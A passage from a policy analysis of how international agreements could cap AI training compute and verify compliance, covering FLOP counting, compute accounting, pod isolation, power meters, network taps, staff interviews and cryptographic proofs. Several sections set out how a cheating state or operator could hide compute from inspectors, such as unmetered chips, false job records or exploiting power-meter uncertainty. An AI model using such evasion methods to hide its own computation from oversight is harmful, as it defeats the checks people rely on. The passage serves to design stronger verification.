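Erben and colleagues report that the largest training runs usually last two to four months, and that one longer than a year is unlikely. If runs last at most a year, a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP allows a site cap of about 32,000 H100-equivalents at top speed. A ban at 10^25 allows only about 320, and a ban at 10^24 only 32, which is four eight-chip servers. A site cap that low would outlaw nearly all commercial AI, so a site cap can replace a limit on runs only if that limit is high. If the limit is low, the parties have to permit large sites and find a way to check what those sites do.

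The one-year figure applies to companies that are racing each other and expect better chips. A government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to wait three years. The rule also assumes that a run stays at one site. If operators can link several sites, the cap has to cover all of them together.

The same arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues set their monitoring line at such a small cluster. Sixteen H100s need two years at top speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so unmonitored chips are too slow to break the main ban in a reasonable time. The line protects the other thresholds less well. At top speed, the same cluster could take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a developer should report, and 73 days to reach the post-training ban of 10^23. At 40 percent of top speed, reaching that ban would take about six months. The draft forbids owners to use unmonitored chips in this way, but nobody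 would check whether they complied.

### What counts toward the total

How much computing a FLOP limit allows depends on how operations are counted. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could fit twice as many operations under the same limit by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, since precision makes little difference to a model's abilities at the same FLOP total. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Equal counting also affects site caps, because a site rated by its 16-bit speed can break a run limit in half the time shown in the table above if its chips work in 8-bit.

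The agreement must also state which chips it covers. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their definition includes hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. They therefore apply the limit to a cluster's combined speed, however its chips are labeled. The rule also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same task, so an owner can't avoid the rule by listing a room of servers as several small groups.

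Drafters disagree more about whether to count training that comes after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In 2024 they found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as the main run, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting each time would be impractical. A year later, Erben and colleagues pointed out that DeepSeek had used about 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model on post-training. They recommended counting it, but said they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

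Even if the limit counts post-training computation, a developer can still improve a model a lot while adding little to the total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a technique adds 1 percent to the computation but has the effect of a fivefold increase, counting that 1 percent hardly helps. A separate, lower limit on post-training, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, at least restricts the techniques that need a lot of computation.

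In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues would count computation if it directly changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for a good play and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from the result. A rule that counted only changes to the weights would have left out more than 99 percent of the computation.

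By the same test, they would exclude synthetic data (text that one model writes for others to learn from) if developers could reuse it for other models. Their practical reason is that an auditor can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. But a recital in the AI Act (a passage explaining the law's intent) lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A treaty with the same ambiguity would let each state choose the reading that suited it.

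Small differences in method can also decide whether a state has complied. Erben and colleagues recommend averaging the hardware and model estimates, but their main text specifies a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic mean. If the two estimates were 1.2 × 10^25 and 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would put the run just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean just below it. The difference hardly matters when the only consequence is a letter to a regulator, but between rival states it could lead to an accusation of cheating. They would need to agree on a tolerance, like the "whoops" clause in the test ban.

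### Adding up the work of several companies

One company may train a model and another may train it further. If the first uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second adds 3 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds a limit of 10^26 even though neither company used that much itself. Erben and colleagues recommend that, when one developer builds on another's model, the count include the original training. The obligation to notify then arises once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold.

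A treaty could adopt the same principle and count FLOP by model instead of by company. Whoever continued the training would have to include the FLOP already used, and inspectors would not have to work out which firms belonged to the same owner. However, the second company would need the first one's figure, which might be a trade secret or be held in a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each state to prevent excessive runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, regardless of ownership. But the draft's thresholds apply to each run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training explains how to add up several post-training runs on the same model. Without such a rule, a developer could stop each run just below 10^23 FLOP and start another.

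A limit also needs a rule for combined models. Suppose ten firms each train a model with 10^25 FLOP and join them into one system that sends each piece of text to the most suitable parts. The total is 10^26 FLOP if the firms add their runs together, but 10^25 if only the largest counts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because the combination probably gains little ability. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation. For a new model made by averaging the weights of several others, Erben and colleagues recommend counting any shared starting model once and adding the computation used separately on each model.

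### When a developer has to give notice

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The deadline therefore depends on when a developer can be said to know that it will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide a project into stages. When a company plans its data center, 3 to 12 months before training, it has only a rough idea of the run's size. It learns more from small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training. They place the duty to notify at the point where the company commits its chips to the final run, when its estimate is reliable and most of the computation still lies ahead. Their estimates of when this happens range from a few days to four weeks before training begins.

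Even if every developer complied, such notice could come too late to enforce a ban. If a developer becomes certain five days before the start, the two-week deadline falls nine days into the run. By then, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have completed 10^25 FLOP, which takes about three days at 40 percent of top speed. The Commission can accept this because it mainly wants to examine the finished model. To prevent a run, inspectors must know about it beforehand, so Scher and colleagues require approval before training starts. The test ban required at least 200 days' notice, but a nuclear test takes months of visible preparation.

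Some developers no longer train in distinct runs. If a company keeps updating the same model indefinitely, it does not commit its chips at any single moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should then begin when the company adopts a training schedule that will pass the threshold within a set period. A treaty would have to specify that period, since almost any continuous program will eventually pass any fixed threshold.

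The content of the notice matters to a state that wants to keep its total computing power secret. Erben and colleagues would have developers report the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency, the size of the dataset and the planned duration. A domestic regulator can keep these details confidential, but a rival government that received them for every large run would soon have a partial inventory of the other side's computing power. The test ban's notices revealed less about the limited quantity, since they stated only whether the planned yield would pass each trigger line. An AI notice could likewise name the site and the starting date and state only that the run would pass the trigger line and stay below the banned level. Inspectors at the site would then have to check whether that was true.

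## Checking a known data center against the limit

When an operator gives notice that a run will stay below the banned size, inspectors at the site need a way to test that claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to clear a data center. The operator can show that its chips are incapable of the banned run, or that the chips spent their time on other work. The first option reveals almost nothing about the operator's business, but it restricts what the chips can do, so a company that trains permitted models will usually have to account for how it used its chips.

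### Sites that could not perform the run

Some sites have too few chips to finish a banned run in any plausible time. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras to make sure nobody adds more, and leave. But Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips in different places could train one model together. Companies that train openly prefer a few large data centers because training is easier that way. A government hiding a banned run might use many smaller ones despite the inconvenience, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

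A large site can also qualify if its operator divides the chips into small groups that can barely communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart suggest "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow link to everything else. The link can carry the text that a pod receives and sends when it answers customers' questions, but not the data that pods have to exchange to train a model together. In the most common way of sharing a training run, each pod holds a copy of the model, processes different data and works out how every weight should change. The pods then average these corrections, called gradients, before they continue. Since there is one correction for each weight, every exchange is about as large as the model.

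Made-up but plausible numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and the correction to each weight takes two bytes. Each pod must then send 200 gigabytes per update. If the same pod were serving customers, it might produce 100,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes per second. A link limited to 1 megabyte per second would carry all of that text, but it would take 2.3 days to send the corrections for one update. For a run with 10,000 updates, data transfer alone would take 63 years.

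One pod working by itself is no threat to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because its 128 H100s would need two and a half years at top speed to reach it. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would need only 90 days, so the pods would have to be smaller.

Inspectors could enforce such a limit with cameras, visits and special networking equipment, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most effective options if states need verification soon, since existing technology would need only minor changes. It is still a design, though, and a link slow enough to prevent joint training may also be too slow for images or video. Developers might also find ways to train with less communication. If pods could exchange gradients a thousand times less often, the 63 years in the example would shrink to 23 days. The parties could slow the link further, but slowing it by more than a factor of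 two and a half would delay customers' text.

### Accounting for the chips' time

If a site's chips can all communicate freely, the operator has to show how they were used. This is called compute accounting, and it must cover enough of the site's chip-hours that those left unexplained are too few for a banned run. Much of the procedure comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later researchers have adapted it.

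The operator first records each job its chips perform, including the program, data, model and hours. It sends the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them. The commitment is usually a hash, a short string computed from the record that would change if the operator altered a single character. The inspectors wait until the commitments arrive, then choose some of the records at random. The operator must produce those records, and a computer that both sides trust repeats part of the work to check whether it gives the recorded result. If the sample passes, the inspectors add up all the recorded chip-hours and subtract the total from the chip-hours the site had available.

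In 90 days, a site with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours, and at 40 percent of top speed it can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a banned run would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16 percent of the total, so the operator has to account for at least 84 percent. If its records show 30 million chip-hours of answering customers and 8 million of permitted training, the remaining 5.2 million are too few for a banned run.

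The requirement becomes much stricter if several sites can pool their work. Ten such sites could together perform 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so each may leave only 1.6 percent of its time unexplained. The same is true if a single site can spread a run over several quarters. An operator that left 5.2 million chip-hours unexplained in each of four consecutive quarters would pass every inspection while accumulating three times the chip-hours a banned run needs. To rule out a run that lasts a year, inspectors could allow only about 4 percent of the site's time to go unexplained.

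These percentages also depend on how efficiently a cheater could use the chips. At top speed, a banned run would take only 6.4 percent of the site's chip-hours in one quarter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, note that real efficiency ranges from below 1 percent of top speed to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An operator could therefore do its permitted work quickly, claim that it took longer, and use the time it saved for something else. To prevent this, one of their methods credits each job only with the time that an efficient operator would have needed:

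chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × assumed share of top speed)

This can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose the example site did only permitted work, at 40 percent of top speed, and the inspectors assumed 50 percent. They would treat a fifth of its time as unexplained, which is more than the 13 percent that a banned run at 50 percent would need. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice, and giving them technical help to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival, which could be politically awkward.

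### Who has to know the site's capacity

The subtraction starts from the total number of chip-hours available. An inspector who learns that 38 million chip-hours are 88 percent of a quarter's total can work out that the site has about 20,000 chips. So compute accounting reveals the size of each site inspected, even if the agreement limits only training runs. After enough visits, the inspecting state would know much of the inventory that a threshold check was meant to keep secret.

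A sealed device could keep the figure from the inspectors. Meters on the servers would count the active chip-hours and send them to the device, which would subtract the verified work and report only whether the remainder was below 6.9 million. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about hidden data, might do the same job. The device would still need the right total. An operator that kept 3,300 chips off the meters could get 7.1 million chip-hours from them in 90 days, enough for a banned run. Baker and colleagues therefore say that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment.

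### How many records to check

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 16 percent of the records are false, 20 checks have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1.6 percent are false, as might happen if ten sites pooled their work, inspectors need about 186 checks for a 95 percent chance. These numbers are about the same whether the site has a thousand records or a million. They assume that each record covers the same number of chip-hours, so inspectors would have to split up large jobs or sample them more often.

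A cheater is less likely to be caught if it combines false records with time that it leaves unexplained. The example operator already has 5.2 million unexplained chip-hours, so it needs false records for only another 1.7 million, which is 4.6 percent of the work it declared. Twenty checks would then find a false record only 61 percent of the time, and inspectors would need 64 checks to reach 95 percent. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If 16 percent of the records were false and re-running the work exposed only half of those it checked, 20 checks would find a false record 81 percent of the time instead of 97 percent.

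Shavit originally proposed sampling chips instead of an operator's records. Firmware, the software built into each chip, would save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a hash of the copy. The timing is random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before a copy was made. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for training records that explain them. The same formula applies, but f is now the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the banned run and recently saved a copy of the weights.

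Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end if the owner has 100,000 H100s. If the owner has 10 million H100s, it would take about 77,000 inspections, because the same run would occupy a much smaller share of the chips. Copies saved before a run passes the limit don't show that it broke the limit, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can set their own threshold lower.

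Shavit also estimates that if each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors could cover a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so the work is manageable. But the plan depends on a full inventory of every owner's chips and on monitoring the supply of new ones. It also requires security features that many chips sold before 2023 lack. Shavit presents it as a high-level design with unsolved problems. An adversary with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its firmware, though inspectors might see the physical damage afterward.

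### Whether a re-run can expose a false record

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original. Inspectors would instead choose a segment at random, start from the weights the developer saved at its start, retrain on the recorded data, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add them. Baker and colleagues think it is feasible to repeat a model's answers to queries exactly if the operator records its random settings, groups the queries in the same way and uses whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly on ordinary graphics chips, although Google DeepMind used fully deterministic equipment to train its first Gemini model. If inspectors accept approximate matches,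 a cheater has some room to make false results look genuine.

A cheater could also exploit the test by hiding precomputed weights in the training data and writing a program that loads them instead of calculating them. The segment would then produce the expected result even though the site's chips had never done the recorded work. Baker and colleagues propose checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program and that the developer can show where samples of the data came from. They list reliable tests against such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

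Re-running also requires the operator to hand over code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart write that, in some possible futures, this information would be comparable in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster" that both states guard. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected state would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they left. Rival states could not use the method until both accepted such a facility, and Baker and colleagues list building one as work still to be done.

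An operator might prefer to prove what its chips did without showing any code, perhaps through their pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government, which could make training look like running models for customers by training 20 percent slower. They think the method might become reliable if inspectors had temporary access to the code and recorded the power pattern of approved work to compare with later use.

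### How much computing a power meter can miss

Power meters might show how much computing took place, and the operator's software can't alter their readings. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total operations from the energy consumed, then checking whether the declared work accounts for that total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much work an operator could hide from such a meter.

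The method is unreliable because operations do not all use the same amount of energy. On an A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of that range came from numerical precision. Even among 16-bit operations the cost varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because the chip switches fewer transistors when it multiplies zeros than when it multiplies more varied numbers. An operator could do its declared work on cheap numbers, let the inspectors assume that the numbers were expensive, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Uncertainty about how much power an idle chip draws provides some more. The hidden operations can't exceed

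(range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The worst case occurs when the declared work occupies 42 percent of the machine's time. In the other 58 percent, the chip can perform 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed, so the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full 16-bit capacity.

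That figure is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that an operator could reach it. It assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once and that the hidden operations multiply zeros, which would accomplish nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an actual deception, comparing honest runs with cheating runs that did the same number of declared operations and used the same total energy. In the best case for the cheater, the hidden operations equaled 41% of the machine's capacity.

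The table applies their results to the example site. At top speed, its 20,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 90 days. The experiments used single A100s, so the last column is only an illustration.

| What the inspectors know or assume | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Hidden work at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and numerical precision of the declared work (upper bound) | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
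| The same (amount hidden in an experiment) | 0.41 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| They also re-run the declared work at the chips' actual clock speed (upper bound) | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| They also assume the hidden work resembles either of two measured AI workloads (upper bound) | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| They also assume that no chip was cold and idle (upper bound) | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

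If inspectors have only a meter and the declared precision, the operator could hide several banned runs. Under the most favorable assumptions, the hidden work at a single site falls just below the 10^25 limit, but ten sites pooling their work could still exceed it ninefold. Every row from the third onward requires inspectors to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for determining it is ready to use. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, re-running the work lowers the upper bound only to about 1.

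If the inspectors could be sure that a cheater would use 16-bit arithmetic, which Kimpson and colleagues consider likely for training an advanced model, the upper bound for the meter alone would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. At the example site, that is still about ten times the limit. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from counters built into the chips, whereas a real inspector would use an external meter, which would include the energy used by cooling and other equipment. They do not provide a version of the calculation for a whole data center. Power meters are therefore useful as a supplement to other evidence, but a poor basis for concluding that a site is within the limit.

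### Recording what leaves the site

Several researchers would monitor the data that enters and leaves a cluster, reasoning that a secret training run is of little use if nobody can get the result out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a tap on every data-carrying wire between the cluster and the outside world. In an optical cable, a passive splitter diverts some of the light to copy the traffic. The tap computes hashes of this copy, while the operator keeps the data itself. Inspectors can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A gateway would remove information hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers, which a later check of the contents would not catch. The gateway is still only a design, and its inventors expect developing a demonstration device to cost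 about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a way to check the data without letting it leave the building. An isolated room inside the data center would hold at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each cluster would receive the same records, repeat the work and check whether the agreement allowed it. A result could leave the room only if all the clusters agreed on it. If nothing was wrong, the result might contain only the hashes the inspectors had asked about.

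Even this arrangement could leak a little information, because a rival's computer might deliberately give a wrong answer and the resulting failure would pass on one bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. They would also need a procedure for innocent errors, because a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can cause a mismatch just as cheating can.

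*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes measuring how much hidden information the site's output could contain. Inspectors would pick an output at random and ask the operator to show how well a permitted computation predicts it from the recorded inputs. The more accurate the prediction, the less hidden information the output could contain.

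Suppose this check limited the unexplained output to one kilobyte per second. Smuggling out a 200-gigabyte model would then take more than six years. But that rate also allows about 250 tokens of text per second, so a forbidden model inside the building could still answer questions for people outside. The check would therefore be much better at keeping a secret model from spreading than at preventing its use. The paper describes possible attacks and a plan for a prototype, but not a working system.

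Traffic records also don't show how much computing took place inside. Cankaya prefers them partly because he thinks total FLOP figures reveal too little about compliance, but inspectors enforcing a FLOP limit would still need an account of the chips' time. As a further check, he suggests filling all of a machine's free memory with random data and then testing whether the data is there. This would erase a half-trained hidden model unless the operator had a copy elsewhere. He estimates it would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the storage drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments.

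Many of the parts for network recording already exist. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that the complete system would withstand a hostile government, and engineers are still studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest connections between AI chips. Monitoring is easiest when chips are used only to answer queries, because a group of a few hundred can work on its own behind one slow connection. For training, the taps would have to surround a much larger cluster or record very large flows of data inside it.

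### Using people as well as instruments

Because every instrument has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. But they also think a cheater could probably get around the technical layers until there is much more research. Precise measurements might also require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

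States could start talking to employees much sooner. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state secure an office near the company and that the company regularly send relevant employees there. If every visit lasted the same length of time, the company could not easily tell who had reported something. Employees could also compare the operator's declarations with what they knew, which might expose a false record that had passed a re-run.

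Interviewing a data center's staff would reveal much less about its computing power than counting its chips, as long as the parties agreed beforehand on what inspectors could ask. The reliability of interviews is hard to estimate, because a government could give the banned run to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. That group could become even smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

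## Proving that a total is under the limit without stating it

Compute accounting usually reveals a site's size, so a rival that inspected every site could add up the state's total. But some limits, such as a cap on several linked sites, have to apply to a total. Cryptographic proofs can show that a sum is under a limit without revealing the sum or any of the numbers in it.

### Adding up hidden numbers

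The commitments described so far are hashes, and adding two hashes together produces nothing useful. Pedersen commitments, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, do allow addition. To commit to a secret number x, the state picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = the remainder when g^x × h^r is divided by p

Everyone knows g, h and p, which the parties fix in advance.

Suppose a state has three sites with 20,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chips, and their combined limit is 80,000. In units of 10,000 chips, the secret numbers are 2, 3 and 1, and the limit is 8. The table uses g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23.

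| Site | Secret number of chips (x) | Secret random number (r) | Calculation | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2^2 × 3^4 = 324 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 2^3 × 3^7 = 17,496 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2^1 × 3^5 = 486 | 3 |

The rival sees only 2, 16 and 3. It multiplies them to get 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 4 is a commitment to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, although the rival doesn't know that the sum is 6. The rival can also calculate a commitment to the unused room under the limit, which is 8 − 6 = 2. To do so, it divides 2^8 by 4 in the same remainder arithmetic and gets 18. (Multiplying 18 by 4 gives 72, which leaves the same remainder as 2^8.)

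The state must now show that the number hidden in 18 is not negative. It does this with a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies within stated bounds. The state writes the hidden number, 2, in binary as 010 and publishes a commitment to each digit, here 3, 8 and 2. The digits stand for fours, twos and ones, so the rival checks that 3^4 × 8^2 × 2 leaves a remainder of 18. The state also proves that each digit is 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, its commitment is a power of h, and if it is 1, the commitment divided by g is a power of h. A standard proof shows that the state knows the exponent in one of the two cases, without revealing which.

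Three binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 7, so the rival learns that the total is between 1 and 8. If the total were 9, the unused room would be −1. Exponents in this small system repeat after 11, so −1 is the same as 10, which needs four binary digits, so the state could not produce the proof.

These numbers are too small to be secure. Site A's commitment of 2 also fits 5 units of chips with a random number of 5, so a cheater could later claim either figure. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second match, though a powerful quantum computer might be able to find one. The other matches also protect the secret, because every possible number of chips fits the published commitment and no computer could determine which one the state chose.

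For n sites and a limit L, the general form is

C1 × C2 × … × Cn = a commitment to x1 + x2 + … + xn

g^L ÷ (C1 × C2 × … × Cn) = a commitment to L − (x1 + x2 + … + xn)

The state gives a range proof, which shows that the second hidden number lies between 0 and L. It also has to give one for each site, because otherwise it could enter −3 for an imaginary site to cancel three real units elsewhere. These methods are mature enough that the cryptocurrency Monero uses them to hide payment amounts.

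### Chips that nobody entered

If the state in the example had a fourth site with 50,000 chips and left it out, its real total would be 110,000, well over the limit, but every commitment and proof above would still be valid. They would also be valid if site B held 60,000 chips instead of 30,000. The proof covers only the arithmetic on the numbers the state entered, so it provides no evidence about missing sites or chips.

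Inspectors can test an entry by visiting the site. For site B, the state would disclose the 3 and the 7, and the inspectors would count the chips and check that these numbers produce the published 16. But these spot checks can reveal the total that the proof was meant to hide. Suppose a state has entered 200 sites, and inspectors open 20 entries at random and find an average of 8,000 chips. They would estimate the total at 1.6 million. If the standard deviation of the sites' sizes were about equal to their average, the estimate would typically be off by only about a fifth. The parties must therefore either open few entries or accept that the rival will learn the approximate total.

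A state can more easily prove that a total is under the limit if outsiders can already see every place the limited objects could be. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a state could pledge to limit its deployed silo-based missiles. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration, and a public random number generator would select silos for the state to show to satellites as empty. A state can't easily leave out a silo, but smaller data centers are easier to leave out because they can look like any other commercial building.

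### A sealed inventory

States have often refused to give a rival a full list of their weapons at the start of negotiations. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, looked for a way for inspectors to confirm upper limits on warhead numbers without first seeing such a list. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, then worked out a scheme for North Korea. The United States had asked North Korea to declare all its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities, but it had reason to fear the list would become a set of targets if talks failed. A sealed inventory would let North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the outset and then reveal a few entries at a time.

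Philippe and colleagues divide a map of the country into a grid of 151,200 points, spaced about a mile apart. The state writes a record for every point, even if nothing is there, and expects to have real sites at only 100 to 200 of them. Each record includes a random number, so the rival can't work out the contents by testing guesses. A second random number, from an outside party, shows that the record is not an old one.

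The state then hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. This top hash commits the state to every record, yet it is short enough for a diplomat to bring on a piece of paper. To open one record, the state reveals it along with the 18 neighboring hashes on the path to the top. The rival uses these to recalculate the top hash and compares it with the one on the paper, without learning anything about the other records. Records can also have layers, so the state can reveal a site's location and type first and the number of warheads there shortly before an inspection.

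If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would prove whether the record for that point listed a site. If it did, inspectors would visit later in the normal course of the agreement. If it didn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. However, the procedure only works if the United States already suspects a site. A rival could also use it to spy, by sending the coordinates of every large building it was curious about and learning which ones the state considered relevant, so an agreement would have to limit the number of queries.

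The North Korean scheme ends with every record open. A state that wanted to hide its total stock of AI chips would have to keep most records closed permanently. It could do this by combining the sealed inventory with the hidden addition described above. Each record would contain a Pedersen commitment to the number of H100-equivalents at that point, and a commitment to zero would look the same as a commitment to 50,000. The rival could multiply all the commitments and check a range proof for the total without learning where any of the chips were. At the same resolution, the United States or China would need roughly 4 million records. These parts all exist, but a chip register would still need to be tested against people trying to cheat it.

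A chip register would also change constantly, because data centers receive new chips and discard broken ones all the time. In the North Korean plan, by contrast, the state agrees not to move weapons between sites, and satellites can watch for movement. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a register that can keep up with changes. Whenever a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends its rival a commitment to a new record and a zero-knowledge proof that the change followed the treaty's rules. The new record contains a hash of the previous one, so the state can't later rewrite the warhead's history. The commitments don't show which warhead they belong to, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, the rival can choose commitments and ask the state to open particular fields, such as the location.

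The rules are rigid. In one of their examples, the treaty requires a rail journey between two Russian cities to take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia then can't produce the normal proof, so it has to mark the record as an exception and explain what happened. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. A chip register might require every chip that leaves one site to arrive at another or be destroyed in front of a witness. Lost shipments and failed servers would then keep producing exceptions, each of which would reveal something about the site.

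Perry and Zhukov's design also relies on databases that the United States and Russia already keep for their own use. Both countries have strong reasons to keep them accurate, because maintaining a second, false set of records could lead to a lost warhead. Inspectors would have less reason to trust the equivalent records for AI chips, which belong mostly to companies, because losing track of a few hundred chips would be only an accounting problem.

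### Proving the size of a training run

A register can support a limit on how many chips a state has, but a limit on training runs concerns what the chips computed. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle support a limit on training runs too, but they have been far too expensive. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that a different design could reduce the extra cost to a few percent.

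Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the model's design, its starting weights, the training data and a maximum number of FLOP. During training, the chips hash some intermediate results at every step, and taps on the network hash the data that passes between servers. The auditor commits to a random number in advance and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change these hashes. That number determines which steps and values the developer must prove. The developer repeats those steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded values follow from the published hash. The auditor receives a file of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the design, the data or the weights.

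The proofs also include a running total of FLOP, which must stay below the published maximum. To exceed that maximum secretly, a developer could train a larger model than it declared, use more data or run more steps. A larger model would not match the hash of the starting weights. Extra steps would show up as extra exchanges between the servers. To detect extra data, the auditor would check whether randomly chosen training examples belong to the declared dataset. Two checks would have a 99 percent chance of exposing a developer that used ten times the declared data, but it would take 49 checks to have the same chance if the developer used only 10 percent more.

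Checking samples instead of everything lowers the cost. The developer proves 4,605 randomly chosen values from each large multiplication. If 1 percent of the values were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. They therefore suggest proving only ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, along with about 10,600 smaller checks, at a total cost of around $326,000. But if an auditor checked 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, a developer that falsified one step would have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. This matters little for a FLOP limit, because a single step adds very little to the total.

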